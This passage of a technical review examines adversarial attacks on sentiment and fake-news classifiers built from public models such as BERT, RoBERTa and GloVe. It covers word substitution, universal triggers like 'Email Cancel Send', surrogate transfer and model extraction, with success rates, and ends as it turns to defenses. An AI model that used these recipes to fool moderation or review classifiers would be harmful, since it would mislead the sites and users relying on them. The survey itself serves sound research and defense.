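Getting that close is much harder with text. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers that the attacker can change by tiny amounts. The short review has only 7,776 fixed versions, and there may be none near the target. It is also harder to match a middle layer, as Wang and colleagues could when the developer had retrained the layers above it. In BERT, the layers above use every token's vector, so for an eleven-token review the attacker would have to match 11 × 768 = 8,448 numbers instead of 768, and the target would have to be the same length as the review.

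The edit closest to the target isn't always the one that fools the victim. Suppose the pooled vector had only two entries, one for sentiment and one for subject and style, and the victim labelled a review negative whenever the first entry was below zero. The negative target is at (−2, 4). One edit of the positive review lands at (0.5, 3), which is 2.7 from the target, and another lands at (−0.5, 0), which is 4.3 away. The attacker picks the first because it is closer, but the victim still labels it positive, whereas the second would have flipped the label. A target with the same subject and style as the original review would reduce this problem.

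Another solution is to aim at the average of many negative reviews instead of a single one. The attacker takes a public collection such as IMDB, computes the average vectors $\mu_{\text{neg}}$ and $\mu_{\text{pos}}$, and looks for the edit that minimises

$$\lVert c(x')-\mu_{\text{neg}}\rVert^2 - \lVert c(x')-\mu_{\text{pos}}\rVert^2 = -2\,c(x')\cdot(\mu_{\text{neg}}-\mu_{\text{pos}}) + \text{constant}.$$

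The squared length of $c(x')$ cancels, so the attacker is looking for the edit that moves furthest in the direction from average praise to average complaint. That direction serves as a guess at the victim's output layer. *Headless Horseman* includes an image attack that likewise used distances to class averages in place of an output layer. At the largest pixel change tested, it lowered a separately trained network's accuracy to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for a standard attack that used the stand-in network's output layer. The result shows that an attacker can do without an output layer, but both networks had learned the same task from the same images, so class averages from a general-purpose language model may not work as well.

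The most serious difficulty is that a text altered to match a negative review's vector may itself become negative. This hardly arises with images, but a good language model's vector shifts for many of the same reasons that a reader's opinion does. The search also tends to select substitutes that the filter should have removed. If the list of substitutes for "funny" contains "comical" and, wrongly, "laughable", then "laughable" will probably bring the vector closer to a negative review's, so the attack will select it. An attacker would need people to check the substitutes beforehand or the finished texts afterwards.

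### An attack on classifiers built from word vectors

As far as they knew, Pal and Tople (2020) were the first to attack text classifiers through the public model underneath, in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*. Their attacker has full access to the base model but none of the victim's training data, and can send the victim a limited number of queries and see its output probabilities. The paper reports success rates of 97% on IMDB, 80% on fake news, and 78% and 39% for two attacks on BERT, also on fake news. The sentiment result therefore comes entirely from an older kind of base model.

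That base model is GloVe, a public table that gives each word the same vector in every sentence. The developer feeds these vectors into a recurrent network, which learns the sentiment task from scratch. Much less of the victim classifier is public than with one built on BERT, because GloVe supplies only the first layer.

The attack begins by scoring words. The attacker submits a single word $w$ as if it were a whole review. If the victim prefers label $o$ to the other label $o'$, the word's score for $o$ is

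$$K_w[o] = p_o - p_{o'},$$

and its score for $o'$ is zero. A word that the victim rates 90% positive therefore has a positive score of 0.8. A text's score for each label is the sum over its words, adjusted for how many words in the vocabulary favour that label. These sums were a good guide to real labels, at least for news. They correctly sorted 97.4% of 4,000 real and fake articles when the scores came from a victim whose developer had fine-tuned the GloVe vectors.

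Scoring the whole vocabulary would take more than 40,000 queries. Pal and Tople submitted only 1,000 common words, then trained a small "shadow model" to predict the remaining scores from the words' GloVe vectors without further queries. To turn a positive review negative, the attack starts with the words that have the highest positive scores and looks up each word's 10 or 20 nearest neighbours in GloVe. It replaces the word with the neighbour that has the highest negative score among those that are the same part of speech, and stops once it has replaced 20% of the words.

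Pal and Tople tried this on 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative IMDB reviews. Two of the classifiers they attacked differed only in whether the developer had used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

| Neighbours considered | Dropout | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 85.8% | 82.8% |
| 20 | No | 94.2% | 95.9% |
| 10 | Yes | 89.6% | 83.9% |
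| 20 | Yes | 95.9% | 97.5% |

The 97% in the abstract is the average of the last row. The victim classifiers were 90.3% accurate before the attack, so if the random sample included reviews they already misclassified, the true flip rates are a little lower. The 80% for fake news is the average of 89.3% for real articles labelled fake and 70.5% for fake articles labelled real.

By our definition this isn't a base-only attack, since the attacker queries the victim 1,000 times. The fake-news results also suggest that GloVe contributes less than the queries do. With 1,000 queries, the shadow model was 89.3% accurate on the remaining words when the developer had frozen the GloVe vectors, but only 62.4% accurate when the developer had fine-tuned them. If the attack depended on inherited features, it should have worked better on the frozen victim. The opposite happened:

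| GloVe vectors in the victim | Real to fake | Fake to real |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 75.3% | 54.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 89.3% | 70.5% |

Pal and Tople explain that the attack relies on the victim's use of "certain words as important features", not on the GloVe vectors. The 1,000 queries reveal many of those words directly, and because the words are common, they make up much of any review.

The study also lacks the controls that would show what GloVe adds. Pal and Tople don't report replacing the same share of words at random, as Jin and colleagues did, or taking the neighbours from a different set of vectors. They compare their 96.7% with published results on classifiers they count as not transfer-learned, and conclude that transfer learning makes classifiers easier to attack. The best of those published results is 97%, from an attack that used unlimited queries. The comparison therefore shows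 that Pal and Tople's attack needs fewer queries, but it is weak evidence about transfer learning.

They also didn't ask people whether the altered reviews kept their meaning. They write that choosing nearby words "guarantees semantic correctness", but GloVe places words close together when they occur in similar contexts, which antonyms such as "good" and "bad" often do. TextFooler's vectors are designed to avoid this. The printed examples are all negative-to-positive flips, and their quality varies. One changes "terrible" to "horrible" and "script" to "screenplay", which is harmless. Another changes "terrible acting, terrible plot" to "unspeakable directing, unspeakable assassination". A third replaces "few" with "several", so the laughs are "several and far between". We therefore can't estimate how many of the 94.2% to 95.9% positive-to-negative flips are valid.

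### Two attacks on a BERT fake-news detector

Pal and Tople also fine-tuned BERT to separate real news from fake, with 92.1% accuracy. They found this classifier robust against the word-score attack and designed two other attacks.

The first exploits length. In the training data, 72% of the real articles reached BERT's 512-token limit, compared with 45% of the fake ones, and the classifier had apparently learned to label short articles as fake. When Pal and Tople cut sentences from 100 real articles, its accuracy on them fell from about 90% to 12%, which is the source of the 78% figure in the abstract. Its accuracy on shortened fake articles rose to 100%.

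This attack exploits a quirk of the news collection. BERT makes the attack possible because its vectors reflect text length, but almost any other text model would too. Someone attacking a sentiment classifier could use it only if the positive and negative reviews in the victim's training data differed in length, and would have to guess which were longer.

The second attack is the closest published counterpart to representation matching on BERT. Pal and Tople chose one real article and one fake article that the victim had classified confidently. They computed the articles' vectors, $v_r$ and $v_f$, with the public BERT. As a check, they compared other articles with these two by dot product, and found that 76% of real articles were closer to $v_r$ and 78% of fake ones were closer to $v_f$. They then took 100 fake articles of fewer than 200 tokens and added sentences from the real article one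 at a time. As the fake articles' vectors moved towards $v_r$, the victim's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 61%, mostly between the fifth and tenth added sentence.

Every added sentence also made the article longer, and the first attack had shown that this classifier associates length with real news. Some of the 39% may therefore be due to length rather than matching vectors. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have had to add equally long passages from other fake articles, or random sentences, but they report neither.

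The developer adjusted all of BERT's weights, but at a learning rate of 0.000001, a twentieth of the lowest rate that BERT's makers recommend. Pal and Tople therefore expected the victim's vectors to stay very close to the public model's. This made the victim more like a frozen model than a normally fine-tuned one.

Applying this attack to sentiment would mean adding sentences from a negative review to a positive one. If those sentences contain complaints, the result is a mixed review, and a negative label may be fair. An attacker could add only neutral sentences, such as plot summary, but these might not move the vector far enough.

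### Searching for triggers on a plain language model

A trigger avoids part of the meaning problem because it leaves the review's own words alone. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers with the victim's gradients. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, replaced the victim with the public base model, which makes theirs a true base-only attack. (Xu's team is not the one that studied word salad in 2020.)

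Their victims were prompt-tuned classifiers, which judge a review by filling in a blank, as in "It was ___." Such a classifier keeps the base model's word-prediction layer, so a phrase that disrupts word prediction in the base model may disrupt the classifier as well. The search needs no reviews and no sentiment labels. Xu and colleagues took ordinary sentences from Wikipedia, hid one word $y$ in each, and looked for the trigger $t$ that minimises

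$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}'|}\sum_{(x',y)\in\mathcal{D}'} \log F(x',t)_y .$$

Here $\mathcal{D}'$ is the set of sentences with a blank, and $F(x',t)_y$ is the probability the base model assigns to the hidden word when the trigger is in the sentence. If the sentence is "The river flows ___ the sea", a good trigger makes the model unlikely to predict "into".

The search works like Wallace's, but it starts from random words and carries the five best triggers forward at each step. Each search used 512 sentences. The blank was always near the start or end of the sentence, with the trigger close by, because a prompt-tuned classifier would have them there.

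The base model was RoBERTa-large, and its best triggers looked like stray text from web pages, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". Xu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned odd associations from badly cleaned web text.

They then tested the triggers on classifiers trained with only 16 examples per label. An attack counted as a success if any of three triggers changed a correct label in either direction. They also used the same triggers on classifiers built from BERT-large, although the triggers were not designed for that model. The table shows averages over four prompt templates.

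| Triggers | IMDB, RoBERTa | IMDB, BERT | SST, RoBERTa | SST, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 random words | 6.0% | not reported | 11.9% | not reported |
| 3 words, one search for all positions | 19.4% | 13.9% | 26.1% | 45.8% |
| 3 words, separate search for each position | 27.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 57.3% |
| 5 random words | 8.1% | not reported | 33.0% | not reported |
| 5 words, one search for all positions | 50.2% | 14.2% | 57.8% | 47.6% |
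| 5 words, separate search for each position | 43.7% | 18.6% | 62.6% | 49.4% |

The comparison with random triggers makes this better evidence than Pal and Tople's. On IMDB, five-word triggers from the search succeeded about 42 percentage points more often than random ones. On SST the difference was at most 30 points, since five random words alone changed a third of the labels. Results also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 31.7 points around the 50.2% success rate on IMDB.

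These figures combine both directions, so they don't give the flip rate for either one. If there are equally many positive and negative reviews, 50.2% could mean that the triggers flipped every positive review and almost no negative ones, or the reverse. More generally, an overall rate $R$ above one half allows a flip rate for positive reviews anywhere between $2R-1$ and 1, so even the 62.6% on SST guarantees only about 25%. An attacker who posts a single review also has to choose one trigger without seeing the results. If at least one of three triggers succeeds on 62.6% of texts, the best of them might succeed on as few as 21%.

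The researchers also placed each trigger between the review and the blank. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's template can't tell whether that position is at the start or end of the review, though putting a trigger at both ends might solve this.

The triggers lack direction because the search objective only makes the right word unlikely. An attacker who wants a negative label could append "It was ___." to public positive reviews and search the base model for a trigger that makes "bad" more likely than "good". This would still need no queries, but we can't tell from the figures above how well it would work.

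### Does the attacker need the right base model?

The BERT columns help show whether an attacker needs to identify the victim's base model first. There's no reason to do so if triggers from one base model work equally well on classifiers built from another. The base advantage is the flip rate with the right base model minus the flip rate with a wrong one.

On IMDB, the five-word triggers seem to depend on the victim sharing the base model they came from. Those from the single search fooled RoBERTa victims on 50.2% of reviews and BERT victims on 14.2%. On SST, the gap for the same triggers was only 10 points, and the three-word triggers worked better on BERT than on the model they came from. These comparisons test one set of triggers on two different victims, and the BERT victims may have been easier to fool in general. A proper test would attack one victim with triggers from two base models.

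Xu and Wang (2024), in *LinkPrompt*, give further reason to doubt that the right base model is essential. They wanted triggers that read more naturally, so they added a second term to the search:

$$\mathcal{L}(t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(t) - \frac{\alpha}{L-1}\sum_{i=2}^{L} F(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

The first term is the earlier objective. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, rewards a trigger of $L$ tokens if the base model assigns each token a high probability given the ones before it. The sum starts at the second token because the trigger has to follow any review, so the first token has no fixed context.

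Five-token triggers came close to 100% success against prompt-tuned RoBERTa-large classifiers on both SST-2 and IMDB for some values of $\alpha$, but the best value differed between tasks. An attacker who has only the pre-trained model can't test several values on the classifier and keep the best, so they should expect a lower success rate.

The same RoBERTa triggers also worked on other models. Five-token triggers with the naturalness term fooled prompt-tuned BERT-large classifiers on 37% to 60% of SST-2 sentences and 43% to 53% of IMDB reviews, depending on $\alpha$. Xu and Wang also tried the triggers on GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that they prompted instead of fine-tuning. It misjudged 23.82% of the SST-2 sentences and 51.04% of the IMDB reviews that it had previously classified correctly. They counted an answer as correct only if the right label appeared among its first five tokens,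 so some of these errors may be rambling answers. They also don't report how random words affected GPT-3.5. Still, since the triggers disrupted a model with a different design and maker, their effect probably doesn't depend much on shared weights.

The new triggers are more natural than the 2022 ones, but they still don't read like ordinary text. "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" is typical. ChatGPT preferred the *LinkPrompt* version of a text to the 2022 version in 92.8% of SST-2 comparisons with five-token triggers, but Xu and Wang concede that the triggers fall short in human evaluations. A person would notice "Loading Results View" in a film review, but might take it for a copying error on a site that collects reviews from other pages.

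### Conventionally fine-tuned classifiers resisted

A conventionally fine-tuned classifier has no word-prediction layer for a trigger to disrupt, only an output layer that reads the classification token's vector. Xu and colleagues therefore designed a separate search for these victims. It looks for the trigger that moves the classification token's vector as far as possible in the base model:

$$\max_t \sum_{x} \lVert c(x, t) - c(x)\rVert_2 ,$$

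where $c(x,t)$ is the vector for text $x$ with the trigger in it. This is the closest that any of these studies comes to the image attack on a conventionally fine-tuned sentiment classifier, and it failed.

| Triggers | IMDB | SST |
|---|---|---|
| 3 random words | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 3 words from the search | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| 5 random words | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| 5 words from the search | 10.5% | 12.0% |

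The three-word triggers did slightly worse than random words, and the five-word triggers beat random words by at most 2.4 points, well within the variation between runs. The researchers plotted the classification token's vectors and saw that fine-tuning had moved them drastically, while adding a trigger hardly moved them.

They conclude that conventionally fine-tuned models are not vulnerable to triggers made on the base model. That is fair for this attack, but a better attack might do more damage. The search rewards movement in any direction, not just towards negative reviews, so a trigger may make a positive review look more positive or move it parallel to the decision boundary. The search also relies on the classification token's vector, which means little in BERT before fine-tuning and perhaps even less in RoBERTa, whose makers dropped the one pre-training task that used that token directly.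 A stronger test would average all the token vectors and move the average towards that of negative reviews.

The image results also leave open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Wang's attack mostly failed on the fully fine-tuned flower classifier, but Chin and colleagues later had much more success against such classifiers by allowing large pixel changes. They also adjusted each image separately, whereas Xu and colleagues used the same few words for every review. The text result therefore resembles the 2018 flower result, and neither settles whether full fine-tuning protects a classifier.

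Prompt-tuned classifiers may not always be this weak. The 2022 study attacked classifiers trained on 32 labelled reviews, and the triggers became less effective when the classifiers were trained on more. A business with thousands of labelled reviews could presumably train a classifier that is harder to attack, whichever training method it used.

| Sentiment classifier | Attacker's queries to the victim | Best reported success | Random words |
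|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GloVe vectors, recurrent network | 1,000 | 95.9% of positive IMDB reviews | not reported |
| Prompt-tuned RoBERTa-large, 2022 triggers | None for the search | 62.6% on SST, both directions | 33.0% |
| Conventionally fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | None for the search | 12.0% on SST, both directions | 10.8% |
| Frozen BERT or RoBERTa with a new output layer | – | No sentiment result in these studies | – |

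The attack should in theory be easiest in the last row's case, because the victim's pooled vectors are identical to the base model's, but these researchers didn't test it. Pal and Tople's frozen GloVe victim doesn't test it either, because its recurrent network was private and the word-score attack doesn't match the victim's internal vectors.

### Newer work

Researchers who study pre-trained encoders now routinely assume that an attacker has the public model but no access to the task built on it. Lei and colleagues make this assumption, as does *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026). Both also assume that adversarial inputs can keep working after the developer fine-tunes the encoder, and both require changes that people can't perceive. That requirement works for images but not for text, because a reader can see even a single changed letter.

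In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) combine a grammatical filter with a penalty on improbable word sequences. Their triggers cut accuracy on SST to as low as 4% when flipping positive predictions to negative, and 12% when flipping negative to positive. These results show that fairly natural triggers can be powerful, but we can't count them as evidence for a base-only attack because it is unclear from the abstract whether the search used the base model or the victim classifier.

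Work on text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector, comes closer to the untested case of a frozen base model. *Sticking to the Mean* (2025) studies "sticky tokens", which pull the similarity between passages towards a typical value when inserted into a text. It compares the effects of inserting sticky and ordinary tokens into the texts of several clustering and retrieval tasks. Sticky tokens did significantly more damage, by 2.23 points on average. In one clustering task, a small model's score fell from 23.11 to 15.02, while a larger model lost only about 1.7% of its score in a retrieval task.

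A developer can build a sentiment classifier by adding an output layer to a frozen embedding model of this kind, and anyone with the public model can look for its sticky tokens. These tokens would not necessarily flip a label. A token that makes every review's vector more typical might push a mildly positive review over the decision boundary, but it would more likely move a rave review close to the boundary than change its label to negative.

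## Do adversarial texts made on one fine-tuned model fool another?

Triggers made on the public RoBERTa barely affected conventionally fine-tuned classifiers, perhaps because the attacker had no sentiment output layer to attack. But an attacker can train one by fine-tuning the suspected base model on public reviews, such as those from IMDB. They can run TextFooler or a gradient attack on this surrogate as often as they like, then send the finished texts to the victim classifier.

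In the published tests on sentiment, texts that fooled one fine-tuned BERT classifier also fooled another in 16% to 49% of attempts, depending on the attack and the dataset. It is less clear how much of that success depends on the attacker using the same base model as the target, because texts also transfer between classifiers built from different base models.

### From the surrogate to the victim

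The transfer rate is the share of texts fooling the surrogate that also fool the victim. If an attack flips the surrogate's label on a share $a$ of reviews, and a share $r$ of those flips transfer, it flips the victim's label on roughly $a \times r$ of all reviews. TextFooler's success rate on MR is 86.6%, so a transfer rate of 40% would give about 35% on the victim. That figure includes texts whose new label human readers would call correct.

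We can see why some texts transfer and others don't by supposing that the developer and the attacker both froze the same base model. A review then has the same pooled vector in both classifiers, and an edit moves it by the same amount $\delta$. Write $u_S$ and $u_V$ for the difference between the positive and negative rows of the surrogate's and the victim's output layers. The edit changes the two classifiers' logit differences by

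$$u_S\cdot\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad u_V\cdot\delta .$$

The attacker controls the change in the surrogate's score, and the victim's score changes with it only to the extent that the two output layers point in the same direction. For example, if the output vectors are $u_S = (2, 0)$ and $u_V = (1.6, 1.2)$ and both classifiers score a review at +2.5, an edit with $\delta = (-1.5, 0.5)$ lowers the surrogate's score to −0.5, which flips its label, but lowers the victim's score only to +0.7. A larger edit with $\delta = (-2.5, 0.5)$ lowers the surrogate's score to −2.5 and the victim's to −0.9, so both labels flip.

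TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so its texts tend to only barely fool the surrogate model. Texts are more likely to transfer if the attacker keeps editing until the surrogate is confidently wrong, but the extra edits may also change the sentiment a human reader sees in the text.

If the developer fine-tuned the whole model, the same edit moves the victim's vector differently. But two copies of a base model fine-tuned on similar reviews may change in similar ways. If they do, the surrogate would resemble the victim more closely than the original base model does.

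### Transfer among 63 classifiers

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained 63 classifiers on each of two datasets, MR (sentences from Rotten Tomatoes) and AG News (news stories sorted by topic). Sixty were older designs, either recurrent networks (LSTMs) or convolutional networks (CNNs), with one to six layers and several kinds of input. The other three were BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT (a compact variant of BERT).

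They used two attacks that replace words with dictionary synonyms. One, PWWS, goes through the words in order of importance, much like TextFooler. The other is a genetic algorithm. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 test texts and tried 500 of the successful adversarial texts on the other models.

Some classifiers are easy to fool with texts from any source, so a raw transfer rate partly measures how weak the attacked model is. To correct for this, Yuan and colleagues trained each design twice from different random starting points and measured how often texts made on one copy fooled the other. They compared the transfer rates from all other source models with this same-design rate. Suppose texts from model C fool model A 70% of the time and model B 50%. If the same-design rates are 90% for A and 60% for B, C falls 20 points short on A but only 10 on B, so C is a better stand-in for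 B than for A.

The table shows how many points the transfer rate fell, on average, when the source differed from the victim in one respect.

| What differed | MR, PWWS | MR, genetic | AG News, PWWS | AG News, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.5 | 4.9 | 28.6 | 3.0 |
| Architecture | 14.5 | 2.1 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Word embeddings | 11.4 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 4.5 | 1.1 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

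Tokenisation mattered most in every column. The base model determines the tokeniser, so this seems to favour an attacker who knows the base model. But we can't tell whether switching from BERT's tokeniser to RoBERTa's would reduce the attacker's success by anything like 28 points. The older designs in this comparison read whole words, single characters or both. Only BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT use word fragments, and no two models in the pool differ solely in their fragment vocabulary.

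For AG News under PWWS, Yuan and colleagues also give average transfer rates between families of models, without the correction.

| Texts made on | LSTM victims | CNN victims | BERT-family victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| CNNs | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Adversarial texts made on the BERT family fooled BERT-family victims about twice as often as texts made on LSTMs did. This 20.6-point gap doesn't measure the effect of sharing a base model, because the family contains three different base models and at most three of the nine source-victim pairings can share one. Comparing individual pairs wouldn't fully separate the causes either, since the three models differ in vocabulary and training as well as in weights.

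Part of the gap may also come from how hard the source model was to fool. Yuan and colleagues found that BERT-family classifiers spread their attention over more words, so that altering a few words rarely changes their predictions. Texts that do fool them probably contain more changes, and a heavily altered text is more likely to fool any classifier. The texts in the last row of the table fooled LSTMs almost as often as they fooled the BERT family, which fits this explanation.

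The same study's results for ELMo, an early language model that Wallace and colleagues also attacked, are a better hint that sharing a base model helps attacks transfer. Ten of the 63 classifiers used ELMo, with different networks on top. On AG News, texts made on ELMo classifiers fooled ELMo classifiers 67.9% of the time, compared with 40.8% for texts from the next best source, the BERT family. However, these ten were also the only models that read words and characters together, so the 27-point gap may reflect the input format as much as the shared pre-training.

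For simple word vectors, using the same vectors as the target classifier made little difference to the attack. Classifiers built on word2vec were wrong on 47.2% of adversarial texts made with word2vec and 48.9% of those made with GloVe.

### Much of the transfer comes from the training data

Yuan and colleagues also attacked classifiers using nothing but word counts. They measured how strongly each word was associated with each label in the training set, using a statistic called pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is high when a word occurs with a label more often than chance would predict. For a positive text, they scored the replacement of word $w$ by synonym $w'$ as

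$$h = \big[\text{PMI}(w,\text{pos}) - \text{PMI}(w',\text{pos})\big] + \big[\text{PMI}(w',\text{neg}) - \text{PMI}(w,\text{neg})\big].$$

Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy" lowers the association with positive sentiment from 6.168 to 0 and raises the association with negative sentiment from 4.109 to 6.478, for a score of about 8.5. The attack applies the highest-scoring replacements that fit the text, changing at most 30% of its words.

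A stronger version scores each replacement by its average effect on six surrogate models instead of by word counts. Neither version queries the victim model. The table gives success rates against the BERT family on MR.

| Attack | Queries per text | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm run on the victim | 167.4 | 92.8% |
| PWWS run on the victim | 98.2 | 78.5% |
| Replacement rules from six surrogates | 0 | 58.3% |
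| Replacement rules from word counts | 0 | 45.1% |

An attack based only on word counts, with no neural network, flipped 45.1% of the labels, compared with 58.3% for the surrogates. This suggests that much of the transfer comes from accidental patterns in the training data that every classifier learns, whatever its base model. The word-count attack was less effective on AG News, where it flipped 19.7% of the labels, compared with 33.0% for the surrogates.

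An attacker under our threat model shouldn't expect these rates. The counts came from the victims' own training sentences, which the attacker doesn't have. The six-model groups the researchers' search selected for MR also included RoBERTa, one of the three victims that the 58.3% covers. Some flips are probably invalid, since one published rule for positive texts replaces "average" with "mediocre".

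Triggers can also transfer between unrelated models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) tested triggers made on an LSTM sentiment classifier against a separately fine-tuned BERT. BERT's accuracy on SST started above 91% on both positive and negative texts, and the triggers cut it by 14% to 51%. The triggers made on the plain RoBERTa did less damage to conventionally fine-tuned classifiers. The two studies differ too much for a close comparison, but together they suggest that training the surrogate on the target's task can help an attack more than using the target's base model.

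### Triggers on classifiers that share a frozen model

The clearest evidence that shared pre-training helps the attacker comes from *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts*, by Li, Liu and colleagues (not the Li behind BERT-Attack). They built sentiment classifiers by training an LSTM, a CNN or a small self-attention network on top of frozen GloVe vectors, frozen FastText vectors (another public table of word vectors) or the frozen last layer of BERT. The BERT versions are close to feature extraction, except that the developer adds a private network instead of only an output layer.

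Their search for three-word triggers needs only one example review. To make that review's gradient more reliable, the search creates ten slightly different copies of the review's embeddings, for instance by adding random noise, and combines the copies' gradients.

Li and colleagues made triggers on the three LSTM classifiers and tried them on all the others. They report each transfer rate divided by the rate for triggers made on the victim itself, so we multiplied by that second rate to get the approximate share of positive reviews labelled negative. The triggers from GloVe and FastText gave the same results here.

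| Victim built on frozen BERT | Triggers made on the victim | Made on BERT with an LSTM | Made on GloVe or FastText with an LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, CNN on top | 20% | 23% | 1% |
| SST-2, self-attention on top | 15% | 23% | 2% |
| Yelp, CNN on top | 14% | 9% | 1% |
| Yelp, self-attention on top | 7% | 5% | 0% |

Attacks transferred better by about 22 points on SST-2 and 5 to 8 points on Yelp when the source and target models shared BERT. The source models in the last two columns had the same type of network on top and the same training data, so neither can explain the gap. The tokeniser might, because BERT splits text differently from a word-vector classifier. The comparison is also between BERT and simple tables of word vectors, so an attacker who mistook RoBERTa for BERT might lose much less.

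Even with the right model, the triggers left more than three quarters of positive SST-2 reviews correctly labeled. Not every flip would be valid, either. The researchers filtered out sentiment words, but "Horrible" and "inedible" still appear among their Yelp triggers, and a rave review that opens with "Horrible" is arguably a mixed review.

Li and colleagues found that pre-trained embeddings mattered more than architecture, and they note that Yuan and colleagues concluded the opposite. The two results may be compatible. Li's team kept all pre-trained weights frozen, whereas Yuan's used word vectors as a starting point, which training may then have changed. Yuan's embedding comparison also covered only different kinds of word vectors, which Li's team likewise found to be nearly interchangeable on SST-2. Triggers made on GloVe classifiers worked 82% to 100% as well on FastText classifiers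 as triggers made on the FastText classifiers themselves.

### Building the surrogate from the victim's answers

In model extraction, an attacker trains a surrogate on the victim model's predictions instead of public labels, so the surrogate also learns the victim's mistakes.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, copied a BERT-large classifier that was 93.1% accurate on SST-2. They fine-tuned another BERT on 67,349 queries, none of which were reviews, at an estimated cost of $62.35. The original classifier had been trained on the same number of examples.

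| Queries | What the victim returned | Copy's accuracy | Agreement with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from Wikipedia | Probabilities | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | Labels only | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Random words | Probabilities | 90.1% | 92.8% |

Hiding the probabilities gave the victim model little protection. With Wikipedia sentences, a tenth of the query budget, which would cost about $6, still gave 89.6% accuracy, and exceeding the full budget brought almost no improvement.

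Models that agree on ordinary reviews may still disagree on adversarial ones. In a question-answering experiment, Krishna and colleagues trained five BERT models on identical data, changing only the random seed. The overlap between the models' answers averaged 90.4 F1 on normal questions from the development set, but fell to 41.2 on random words. Adversarial texts are less odd than random words, so agreement may fall less on them.

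Krishna's team measured how well the copy imitated the victim. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) also attacked the copy and sent the resulting adversarial texts to the victim. They copied one sentiment classifier trained on Trustpilot reviews, using 22,142 queries at a cost of about $22, and another trained on Yelp reviews, using 520,000 queries at a cost of $520. The queries were Amazon reviews, and the copies came within 1.5 points of the victims' accuracy.

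Their main attack uses the copy's gradients to find the most influential words and then misspells them, for example by writing "0h" for "oh". They also ran other attacks on the copy, including TextFooler. The table shows how often the victim misclassified the resulting texts.

| Attack on the surrogate | Trustpilot | Yelp | Yelp, five times the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspellings guided by gradients | 48.6% | 35.5% | 43.3% |
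| TextFooler | 27.5% | 17.3% | 21.9% |

When the victim returned only labels, the rates for misspellings fell to 40.2% on Trustpilot and 21.6% on Yelp. Readers would usually still understand a misspelled review, so more of these flips may be valid than with synonyms, though a moderator would notice the errors. The victim misclassified 14.5% of ordinary Trustpilot reviews, so some of the Trustpilot failures might have happened without the attack. As in most of these studies, the rates combine positive and negative texts.

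Tens of thousands of queries is far more than the few our threat model allows. But if a site shows a sentiment label beside every customer's review, an attacker might be able to train the surrogate on those labels without sending any queries.

### How much does the right base model add?

He et al. come closest to measuring the advantage of sharing a base model for fully fine-tuned classifiers. On AG News, they built victims and surrogates from both BERT-base and BERT-large and tested every combination.

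| Victim | Surrogate from BERT-base | Surrogate from BERT-large | Gain from the right base |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 47.5% | 37.2% | 10.3 points |
| BERT-large | 42.7% | 59.3% | 16.6 points |

The victim is the same across each row, so its own weakness can't explain the difference. The two versions of BERT were pre-trained on the same text, and they share a vocabulary if both are cased or both uncased. In the first row, the BERT-base copy's texts transferred better even though that copy was slightly less accurate than the BERT-large copy (90.5% against 90.7%), so the gain doesn't come from a more accurate surrogate either.

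This still doesn't show that the shared weights are responsible. BERT-large has twice as many layers, and classifiers of the same size may share weaknesses even if trained separately. The experiment also covers news topics, not sentiment, and He and colleagues give only one figure for each combination, so we don't know how much the gains would vary if they retrained the models.

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually share a tokeniser, architecture and pre-training text, and in these experiments the victim and surrogate were often trained on the same labelled data too. As of October 2026, no published study of sentiment classifiers appears to have separated these factors. Doing so would require base models that differ only in their weights. For generative models, researchers have found that the inputs that transfer best to a fine-tuned model are those optimised on its own base.

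Within the BERT family, Yuan and colleagues found that adversarial texts transferred slightly better when they were made on models pre-trained on more data. If the victim is built on a weak base model, a surrogate built on a stronger one might therefore work as well as one that shares the victim's base model, or even better.

An attacker who can't identify the base model could also build surrogates from several candidates and look for texts that fool their averaged output. Yuan and colleagues found that texts made this way transferred better than texts made on a single surrogate, sometimes even one with the victim's own architecture. Using more than six models brought little further gain. Their groups consisted mostly of LSTMs and CNNs, so it remains untested whether six fine-tuned language models would let an attacker skip identifying the base model.

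## What can the owner of a classifier do about it?

The owner of a sentiment classifier can try to hide its base model, make the classifier harder to fool, or both. Hiding the base model gives less protection, because an attacker may still succeed with a surrogate built on a different model. The evidence that hiding it helps also comes from research on images, whereas researchers have tested several defenses against adversarial texts on sentiment classifiers.

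### Moving the classifier's features away from the base model's

The image attack works best when the victim computes nearly the same features as its base model. Wang and colleagues therefore retrained their victims to compute different ones. The retraining adjusts every layer to minimise the usual classification error, subject to

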